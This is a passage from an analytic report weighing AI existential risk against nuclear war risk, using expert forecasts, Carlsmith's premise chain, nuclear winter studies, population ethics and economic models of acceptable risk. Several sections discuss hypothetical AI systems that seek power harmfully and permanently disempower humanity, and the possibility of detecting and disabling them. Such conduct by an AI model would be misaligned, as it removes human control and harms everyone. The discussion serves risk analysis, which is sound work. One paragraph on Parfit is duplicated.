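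Experts thought the crisis network would reduce the risk more than failsafe reviews would, but by their estimates the money would be better spent on the reviews, because funding would do more to get them adopted. By the superforecasters' estimates, the money would be better spent on the crisis network. In each group, the median participant thought all six policies together would cut the risk by nearly half or more, so people whose estimates of the danger differ fivefold can still agree that governments could reduce it.

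This research does not estimate how much an enforced halt to AI would add to the risk of war, but it does show that researchers can put such a question to a panel. For example, the question "If the United States and China sign a verified slowdown by 2028, how likely is a nuclear catastrophe by 2045?" has the same form as the questions about crisis networks.

#### What a median hides

A single estimate can hide enormous disagreement among forecasters. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Their answers ranged from 1 in 20 billion to 1 in 5,000.

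Most studies report medians because one extreme answer can't move them. But to calculate expected loss, a planner who thought each of the eight forecasters equally likely to be right would use the mean. The highest answer alone would make that mean at least 1 in 40,000, however small the other seven were. The choice between a median and a mean can therefore matter more than the choice of panel, and it is partly a decision about how much weight to give the most worried forecaster.

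### The expert panel since 2025

More recent AI forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Most of the early questions were about adoption. For example, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist in 18% of American working hours and use 7% of the country's electricity. The same experts will answer again as the technology changes, so the panel will eventually have the kind of record that the 2022 tournament lacked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that by spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months.

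The panel considered several scenarios for AI in 2030, and the average expert answered 23% for the one with rapid progress. This figure is easy to mistake for the probability of that scenario. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would later say the scenario matched reality best. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected about a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its wording. A planner would have been wrong to use the original figure as a probability in an expected-loss formula.

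In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, first from any cause and then from disasters directly caused by AI. Asking the same people both questions improves on the tournament, which compared AI experts with nuclear experts. But because the second question covers only disasters "directly" caused by AI, a nuclear war that grew out of a race to build AI might count only towards the first.

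### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

An expert who simply states a probability gives other people little to check. A structured model shows which steps the number depends on.

Engineers often use fault trees, which trace a disaster back through the events that could cause it. If the disaster requires several events together, an AND gate joins them, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, an OR gate joins them. For example, two independent causes with a 20% chance each give a combined chance of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

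The six conditions in Barrett and Baum's model of a superintelligence catastrophe form a tree of this kind. Three lead to an AI that people cannot control, and the other three to an AI that behaves dangerously. Both must happen, so an AND gate joins the two halves. The model also includes measures that could break the chain, such as boards to review risky research and AI systems that police other AI systems. An analyst with numbers for every part could compare policies by changing the numbers for the steps each policy affects. Barrett and Baum left the numbers out because they thought many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

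Fault trees became established in nuclear safety after a 1975 American study of reactor accidents. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that the method transfers badly to AI because it assumes analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail. That is realistic for a reactor, but not for a general-purpose AI that people use in so many different settings.

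#### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to such a chain of premises. It deals with AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how having power would help them. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
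| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to make them safe than to make dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

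0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the probabilities of the premises can produce a shift that large. Raising the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points each gives a result of 12%, and lowering them by 10 points each gives 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise deserves 30%, 40% or 50%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% partly with his mood.

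Forecasters have underestimated AI progress since then, so the probability given to the first premise may now look too low. Raising it to 95% and keeping everything else the same would give an overall probability of 7.5%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether people will be able to control these systems, and progress in building them is weaker evidence about that.

Splitting an argument into more premises also tends to lower the final probability, because people hesitate to call any premise 99% certain. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating the argument with three premises, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also noted that the product is a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe without every premise being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two for that.

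#### Survival stories and shared causes

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask instead how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories", all of which must fail for AI to destroy humanity. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research that would make it so. If AI did become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals would.

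Suppose that each story has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the same circumstances could undermine all four. If AI progress is very fast, for example, scientific obstacles have obviously not stopped it, governments have less time to agree on a ban, and researchers have less time to work on safe goals and reliable detection. Imagine an even chance that progress is fast, with each story 90% likely to fail if it is and 10% likely to fail if it isn't. Each story still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that they all fail is now much higher:

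0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

The danger is more than five times greater, though no single estimate has changed. Analysts who build a model by asking different experts about different steps can easily make this mistake. Carlsmith's method avoids it in principle, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But he warned that people may struggle to imagine how much they would change their minds if those steps did happen.

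In these stories, survival means surviving AI. If governments enforced a ban by bombing data centres and a nuclear war followed, the ban would still count as a success as long as humanity survived. Carlsmith's 5% estimate also excludes disasters that do not centre on AI seeking power. The planner therefore cannot use either model to judge whether the enforced halt is worth its risk of war.

### Putting numbers on scenarios

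Published scenarios usually lack estimates of probability and loss. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that scenario writers get these estimates by working with insurance underwriters, whose job is to price events that may never happen.

American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a government questionnaire, they estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The questionnaire specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. This covers the scenario and the damage in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, but not the probability. Under the proposal, one team would regularly write AI catastrophe scenarios in similar detail, underwriters would estimate both the probability and the losses, and decision-makers would use the combined results.

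Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, each Z is the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total loss. In the simplest version, the expected total is the expected number of catastrophes times the average loss. If a kind of disaster happened once every 200 years on average and killed 10 million people each time, the expected toll over 20 years would be 0.1 × 10 million, or 1 million deaths.

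Analysts can only add up the kinds of disaster someone has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. Analysts who rely only on past events effectively give an unprecedented AI disaster a probability of zero. Writing new scenarios shrinks the unimagined group, and underwriters can then give less weight to scenarios that are frightening but far-fetched. The proposal keeps writers and underwriters independent of each other, which makes sense because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it too convincing.

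The mathematical model in *Dark Speculation* shows that this process can improve on history alone under certain assumptions, but that is not evidence that real underwriters would estimate the risks accurately. An insurer who misjudges the risk of house fires loses money within a few years and learns from it. Insurers can't learn about human extinction this way, and none would survive to pay a claim. We could therefore infer very little about the probability of extinction from the price of a policy against it.

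Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, write that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with "limited methods for assigning probabilities" to scenarios or for comparing their importance. European rules already call for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but they don't define the term, and there is no consensus on what it means.

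One proposal is to use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. A network could include the speed of AI progress as a common influence on all four survival stories, which would avoid the error of treating them as independent. But this method requires many estimates. An event with six yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 64 combinations, and experts find it hard to give even a few reliable ones.

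### When AI risk and nuclear risk are the same risk

Researchers usually ask about nuclear war and AI separately, but either could lead to the other. Participants in the 2022 tournament named nuclear weapons as one way an AI might kill people, and said they were unsure how advanced AI would affect nuclear risk. The nuclear question covered deaths from any incident involving nuclear weapons, so deaths in a nuclear war started by an AI could count toward both the nuclear and AI questions.

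Adding the superforecasters' medians for the two catastrophes gives about 6% by 2100. If half of the AI catastrophes involved nuclear weapons and the forecasters had counted them in both answers, the correct total would be about 5%. A forecaster might also treat a nuclear war over a race to build AI as an ordinary nuclear war, in which case a planner who consulted only AI forecasts would miss that risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), produced with the forecasting platform Metaculus, is one of the few projects that cover both subjects together.

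After the tournament, its organisers asked forecasters how likely AI would be to cause human extinction by 2100 if people built AGI by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. These increases don't measure the benefit of a halt that delays AGI beyond 2070. A world in which AGI never arrived because the research proved too hard is very different from one in which governments stopped it by force. The organisers didn't ask about a forced halt, so the answers don't account for any wars fought to impose one.

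## How bad nuclear war and extinction would be

In the planner's example, nuclear war killed 2 billion people and extinction killed 8 billion. Researchers can check the figure for war with models of climate and farming. The figure for extinction depends mainly on the moral question of whether to count people who would never be born.

### Soot, cold and famine

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger, many of them in countries that no bomb had hit. Bombs on cities would start huge fires, and the smoke would contain black soot. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years because sunlight heats it and lifts it higher. It then spreads around the world, blocks some sunlight and cools the ground.

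In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University put six amounts of soot into a climate model and fed the results into crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would have no food by the end of the second year. Four of the six cases show the range.

| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
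| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, calories from the main crops fall by 7%, a bigger drop than any since United Nations records began in 1961. In the largest, farmland cools by almost 15°C at the worst point and crop calories fall by about 90%. The planner's figure of 2 billion deaths is close to the estimate for a war in South Asia using 250 large weapons. A war between the United States and Russia could kill more than twice as many people.

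Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, reports on a University of Exeter simulation of a nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1°C on average in the first year, with drops of up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the disruption lasts about six years. Around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material falls in the Southern Hemisphere. The Exeter researchers assumed 5 million tonnes of soot, a standard figure for comparing simulations, so their results aren't evidence of how much soot such a war would produce.

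### Why scientists disagree about soot

Scientists largely agree that a great mass of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. They disagree about how much would get there.

In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills and colleagues studied a war in which India and Pakistan each detonate 50 weapons of 15 kilotons, sending a total of about 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. They calculated that the soot would take 8.7 years to fall to about 37% of its original amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier work. Populated areas would lose 20% to 50% of their protective ozone.

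Reisner et al. (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, modeled a similar war but also simulated the fireballs and the spread of the fires. They work at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons. They found slight, short-lived changes in temperature, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the disagreement to how each group estimated the soot and what kind of fire it expected in a crowded city.

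In 2020 researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, modelled individual smoke plumes in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They found cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if the weapons burned dense city centres, according to ZME Science, and little or none if they burned suburbs. The death toll may therefore depend on which targets commanders choose and how much there is to burn at each.

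Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, sees an institutional pattern in the dispute. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because if the cooling is severe, a country could win a nuclear war without suffering any retaliation and still starve, which makes a first strike a much less credible threat. Ross also accepts that the university scientists wanted to warn the public, so neither side was politically neutral. These motives are a good reason to check each side's assumptions, but they don't show who is right about the fires. The pattern also isn't a neat one, since Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found substantial cooling from fires in dense cities.

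The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and gave no death toll for any war. It found relatively large uncertainties about how cities would burn, what the fires would emit, and how people and economies would respond. These uncertainties accumulate at each step between the explosions and the effects on harvests.

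The committee also criticised earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire all their weapons, when about half was more likely. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the Rutgers team's largest war. But halving the number of weapons would probably not halve the soot, because the first few hundred would hit the places with the most to burn. In the Rutgers scenarios, a war with 500 weapons produces almost three times as much soot per weapon as one with 4,400.

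Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who worked on the Rutgers estimates, writes that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth (abstract for CISAC's Stanford University lecture *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, 2026). A United Nations panel's report, expected in 2027, may narrow that range. The break-even loss in the planner's example is 5.5 times the war's death toll. For now, that loss could be about 2 billion deaths if a large war killed only the 360 million people in the direct path of the weapons, or about 28 billion if it killed 5 billion.

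### What people could do about the famine

The Rutgers estimates of hunger assume that countries stop trading food, that each one feeds as many of its own people as it can, and that half the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people instead. The estimates depend on these assumptions as much as on the amount of soot. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people would have no food under these assumptions, but there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world.

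After the largest war, however, even with all these measures, an equal share of food would be about 1,080 calories a day, less than a human body uses at rest. Everyone would eventually starve if food were shared equally, so people could survive only where they had more than an equal share.

Food trade might not stop completely, but countries surely would not all share their food. Russia and the United States, which export large amounts of food, would have some of the worst harvests, and their governments would be under great pressure to keep what was left. Countries in Africa and the Middle East that rely on food imports would suffer even if their own harvests were fairly good.

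The Rutgers team also left out several factors that could change the result. Farmers could switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and people could eat seaweed, mushrooms or protein that factories make from gas, but the team doubts that these changes could happen fast enough to affect the second year's food supply. Food production could also be lower than estimated, because farmers might lack fuel and fertiliser, and a damaged ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light.

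Some researchers want governments to prepare such foods in advance. Others worry that leaders who think their countries could survive a nuclear winter will be less afraid of starting one. A supporter of preparation compared this to seat belts, which may make some drivers a little less careful but still save lives. The supporter also estimated that leaders' reduced fear would cancel only about 1% of the benefit. The estimate was based on Cold War arsenals, which shrank by only about 20% when leaders learned that a war might kill ten times as many people as they had thought. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows how much the fear of nuclear winter contributed to the reduction. But a government that can't prevent a war between other countries has little to lose by preparing.

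### Would civilisation recover?

Five billion deaths would still leave 3 billion people alive, who might be able to rebuild.

One analyst who thinks people have exaggerated the most extreme risks of nuclear war calculated the annual chance of extinction from three numbers. The analyst put the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in a given year at 1.31%, the chance that this leaves the world with too little food at 4.22%, and the chance that the shortage ends in extinction at one in a million:

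0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 1 in 1.8 billion

The analyst combined this with an even lower figure based on past wars and settled on an annual risk of about 6 in a trillion. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a risk about 600,000 times higher.

The one-in-a-million estimate is the weak point. The analyst based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, and argued that hungry humans would be in much the same position as any other mammal. One critic replied that this is the rate at which mammal species die out in general, not in a famine. Another warned against relying on one model. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is at least 1 in 100,000, the overall risk is at least 1 in a million, however small it is in the other 90% of cases.

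Still, there are good reasons to think extinction is very unlikely. The cold would not affect all regions equally. In the Rutgers model's largest war, Australia would produce about 24% more of its main crops and fish in the second year than in a normal year, because its wheat would do well in cooler weather. Several forecasters in the tournament thought that at least 5,000 people would survive in places such as New Zealand, Madagascar or the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Even Luke Oman, who helped write a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would have only a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction.

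Civilisation might not recover from a nuclear war even if some people survived. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from the explosions, when people most needed working governments. Earlier generations have also used up much of the coal and oil that is easy to reach. But survivors would have books, tools, scrap metal and crops bred over thousands of years. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover even if 99% of people died. That would leave about 80 million people, many times the world's population when farming began.

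The more serious reply to the sceptical analyst is that a war could permanently lower the value of the future even if it caused no severe nuclear winter and civilisation recovered. This reply also counts against maxipok. Suppose a nuclear war destroyed most of Russia and the NATO countries just before someone built AGI. A surviving dictatorship might then control the technology and use it to stay in power permanently. Countries might also release biological weapons during the war, or lose the habit of cooperating on other dangers.

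The analyst accepted that these effects matter but doubted that they justify a focus on nuclear war. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a permanent dictatorship is, and one could arise without a war, so it may be better to work on that danger directly. This is a fair point about where to spend money, but a planner facing a 27% risk of war has a different problem and can't leave these effects out just because they are hard to estimate.

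### Peace, a war that kills 99%, and a war that kills everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was "very much greater".

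Parfit's reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the last 1% of people survive and rebuild, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead, but if they die too, human history ends. He thought this should persuade people who want as much happiness as possible, because most possible happiness is in the future. He thought it should also persuade people who care more about science, art and moral progress, since the greatest achievements may still be to come.

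With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill the remaining 80 million. Parfit's answer, that the step from the 99% war to extinction is worse than the step from peace to that war, is therefore correct only if the loss of all future generations is worse than 7.84 billion deaths.

Parfit's answer also depends on recovery. Let F be the badness of losing the future, in billions of deaths, and q the chance that the survivors of the 99% war never rebuild. The two differences are then:

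- from peace to the 99% war: 7.92 + qF
- from the 99% war to extinction: 0.08 + (1 − q)F

If q, the chance that civilisation never recovers from the 99% war, is 50% or more, the difference between peace and that war is larger than the difference between that war and extinction, however many lives the future is worth. Someone who thinks civilisation would probably never recover can therefore accept Parfit's view of the future's value and still give the popular answer that the first difference is larger.

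#### Do possible people count?

Parfit's argument relies on an impersonal view, which counts the absence of possible future generations as a loss. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction would leave no future people to be worse off, so on this view it is bad mainly because it kills everyone alive. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in a 2026 model of when to build superintelligence.

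How extinction compares with a war depends enormously on the choice of view. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) quotes Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives and their main estimate of 10²⁴. Suppose humanity fully recovers from a war that kills 2 billion people.

| What counts | Loss from extinction | How many times worse than the war |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion lives | 4 |
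| Future people too, cautious estimate | 10¹⁴ lives | 50,000 |
| Future people too, main estimate | 10²⁴ lives | 500 trillion |

If a war between the United States and Russia killed 5 billion people, the 4 in the top row would fall to 1.6, so on a person-affecting view the war would be more than half as bad as extinction.

Many people find the person-affecting view natural. It explains why couples have no duty to have as many happy children as they can, and why failing to create someone seems so different from killing someone. But Parfit found a serious problem with it. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, almost no one alive would have existed under a different policy. If a government uses up the world's resources, the people who later suffer would never have existed under a more careful policy. As long as their lives are worth living,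 a strict person-affecting view implies that the government did not make them worse off, yet most people still think the policy is wrong.

The person-affecting view may also give extinction more weight than the number of deaths alone would. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do, from cancer research to writing novels, would seem pointless to them if they knew humanity would end soon after their own deaths. Extinction would therefore deprive living people of some of the value of their life's work, as well as years of life.

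A planner can give some weight to each view. If each possible future person counted one ten-thousandth as much as a living one, the cautious estimate of future people would still count as much as 10 billion living people, more than are alive today. A planner who rejects the impersonal view therefore has to be very sure that it is wrong, or refuse to settle moral doubts by multiplying weights by numbers of people.

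### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether Parfit was right about public opinion. Their 2,507 participants came from the British and American public and from British universities. In the main experiment, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who put them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

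Only about 23% of participants found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. Other participants, chosen at random, saw different versions. The share rose to a little under half when the victims were zebras, and was similar when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It reached about half when the researchers asked participants to think about the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when they told participants that any survivors would go on to enjoy a very long future, much better than the present.

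The pattern suggests that most people think first of the individuals who would die, and pay more attention to the end of the species when there are fewer deaths to picture or when the victims are zebras. The answers to the last version also suggest that many people value future generations, provided those generations live well. But that version promised a wonderful future, which nobody can guarantee in reality. Asking people to think about the long term may correct an oversight, or it may hint at the answer the researchers want. In a small group of people already committed to reducing existential risks, more than four in five found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

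*Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found that people generally think it good to add a happy person to the world and bad to add an unhappy one, which fits the impersonal view, but that they give suffering more weight than an equal amount of happiness. *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2023) studied 2,147 people in the United States and China, who wanted governments to spend much more on preventing extinction but saw it as one important problem among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought the chance would have to be about 30% before preventing it became the top priority. Arguments did little to change participants' minds.

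Experiments like these show what people judge, and most people could be wrong about extinction, as majorities have been about slavery. A democratic government still has reason to care about the results, because it is taking risks on behalf of people who mostly don't share Parfit's view. The results also show that people's answers can change greatly depending on how a survey describes the future, so an official who cites public opinion on extinction should say exactly what the public was asked.

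### Could the future be worse than nothing?

Estimates such as 10¹⁴ future lives count every life as a gain. Kruus separates two claims in the usual argument, that the future's expected value is enormous and that it is positive. If the future contains more suffering than good, a larger future would be worse.

Other futures besides a permanent dictatorship could be worse than extinction. A civilisation could spread factory farming to other planets, or create vast numbers of suffering digital minds, perhaps without realising they could suffer. A future might be bad overall even if most people in it were happy. If one terrible life outweighs ten good ones, then a world where nine people in ten live well and the tenth has a terrible life is worse than an empty one.

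Nuclear war could be worse than extinction if the survivors end up under a cruel government that never falls.

People who expect a good future can point out that people live longer than they used to, far fewer children die of disease, and many societies now give moral consideration to groups they once excluded. Kruus doubts that anyone can project these trends very far. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' forecasts became little better than chance about five years ahead, and demographers and climate scientists rarely project beyond about a century. But estimates of the value of the future assume that people will be well off on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Kruus also cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that the growth of knowledge shapes history and that nobody can predict it, because anyone who knew a future discovery would already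 have made it.

If people know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, the good and bad possibilities cancel out and its expected value is zero. Only effects on the nearer future then matter. Kruus calculates that in this extreme case, reducing existential risk would do less good per dollar than some global health charities.

But the cancellation has to be almost exact. Suppose the future holds 10¹⁴ lives and is either good or equally bad. If the chance that it is good is 51%, its expected value is still 2% of 10¹⁴, or 2 trillion good lives. There is some reason to expect that a good future is slightly more likely, because people usually try to get what is good for them and avoid suffering, and very few want suffering for its own sake. But the same arithmetic works in the other direction, and a 51% chance of a bad future would make survival look like a disaster of the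 same size.

Another reply is that survivors can change course. If they later learn that their civilisation is causing terrible suffering, they may be able to stop it. This is a good reason not to welcome extinction out of pessimism. It is weaker in the case of a permanent dictatorship, whose rulers might not care about the suffering.

### Does survival now buy a long future?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that even a good future is worth little if it is likely to be short. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of the future, including this century, is v/r. At a risk of 20% per century, that is only five times the value of a single century.

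Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr, so the gain is:

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) is worth exactly one century of human life, whether the risk was 1% or 50%. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but also that the future being saved will probably be shorter. In Thorstad's model, a high risk therefore does not support the conclusion that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important, although many people who warn about extinction reason this way.

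The usual answer is that the present danger is temporary. If this century's risk is 20% but later risks fall to 0.1% per century, humanity can expect about 1,000 more centuries if it survives this one. Removing this century's risk then adds about 200 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with one if the risk stayed at 20% every century. Humanity might become this safe by spreading to other planets, by building institutions that control dangerous technology, or with the help of trustworthy AI.

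Thorstad doubts that any of these would work well enough. New technology has created most of today's risks and will probably create more. Settling other planets would take a long time and would not protect people from dangers that could follow them there. The risk would have to fall very far and stay low for a very long time, and people who expect this need an argument for it.

A defender can reply that even a small chance of lasting safety is enough. If there is a 10% chance that later risks fall to 0.1% and a 90% chance that they stay at 20%, removing this century's risk is worth about 21 centuries. This reply is reasonable at 10%, but it faces the problem of fanaticism if the chance of lasting safety is much smaller.

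Thorstad's model greatly lowers the value of preventing extinction, but not to the person-affecting figure. At current population levels, five centuries amount to about 50 billion lives of 80 years each, roughly six times the number of people alive now. A shorter future also makes any permanent damage from a nuclear war less important, so the billions of deaths in the war itself would make up a larger share of the total harm.

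## Economic models and thresholds of acceptable AI risk

The planner's table scores every acceptable future as zero, so it gives no reason to build advanced AI. Economic models include the benefits by treating AI as a gamble that could make people much richer or let them live much longer. Economists use these models to calculate the highest risk of extinction that those gains would justify. The answers range from zero to more than 97%, mostly because of differences in a few assumptions about how much people gain from money and extra years of life.

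### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked how long people should run an AI that might kill them all. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which a journal published in 2024, AI raises economic growth to a rate g and carries a constant annual risk δ of ending humanity. If people run it for T years, consumption per person rises from c₀ to c, and S is the probability that humanity survives:

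c = c₀ × e^(gT)

S = e^(−δT)

To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume c every year from then on. Let u(c) be the wellbeing that a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counted as zero. Expected wellbeing is then proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(c)

Running the AI slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is δ × u(c), the added risk times what people would lose. The benefit is g × c × u′(c), the added consumption times the wellbeing that each extra unit brings. People should stop when the two are equal, which happens when:

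u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the right side is 10. People should therefore run the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth 10 years of consumption.

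How rich that is depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a risk-aversion coefficient, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, with no upper limit. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

| Annual risk | γ | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
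|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | None | 0% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of consumption. For that value to go from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving 40 years at 1% annual risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With a coefficient of 2, the value of a year is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57.

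In the bottom row, growth divided by risk is 5, which is less than the value of a year of life, so people should never switch the AI on. The threshold is an annual risk of about 1.7%, which is the 10% growth rate divided by 6, the value of a year of life. With log utility, the best choice at 1% annual risk is to accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction, while at 1.7% it is to have no AI at all. Jones says that his 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and nobody else can measure the risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below the threshold.

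He also points out that poor people should be more willing to accept the risk. For someone who consumes half as much as the average American, with a coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption. At a 2% annual risk, which the average American should refuse, the poorer person would want to run the AI until their consumption had risen by 71%, at a total risk of about 10%. Extinction would kill both of them, so somebody has to decide whose preference counts. The calculation also assumes that the poorer person's income would grow as fast as everyone else's.

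### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version of the model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI, and any survivors enjoy permanently faster growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows total wellbeing over time, with later years discounted, in the model's own units and for a coefficient of 2.

| If the AI does not kill everyone | Total wellbeing | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
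|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | |
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth, and the death rate halves | 458 | 29.0% |
| Infinite consumption, and the death rate halves | 467 | 30.4% |

Each percentage is the share of the new total that people could lose and still be no worse off than without AI. For example, 1 − 325/458 is 29%.

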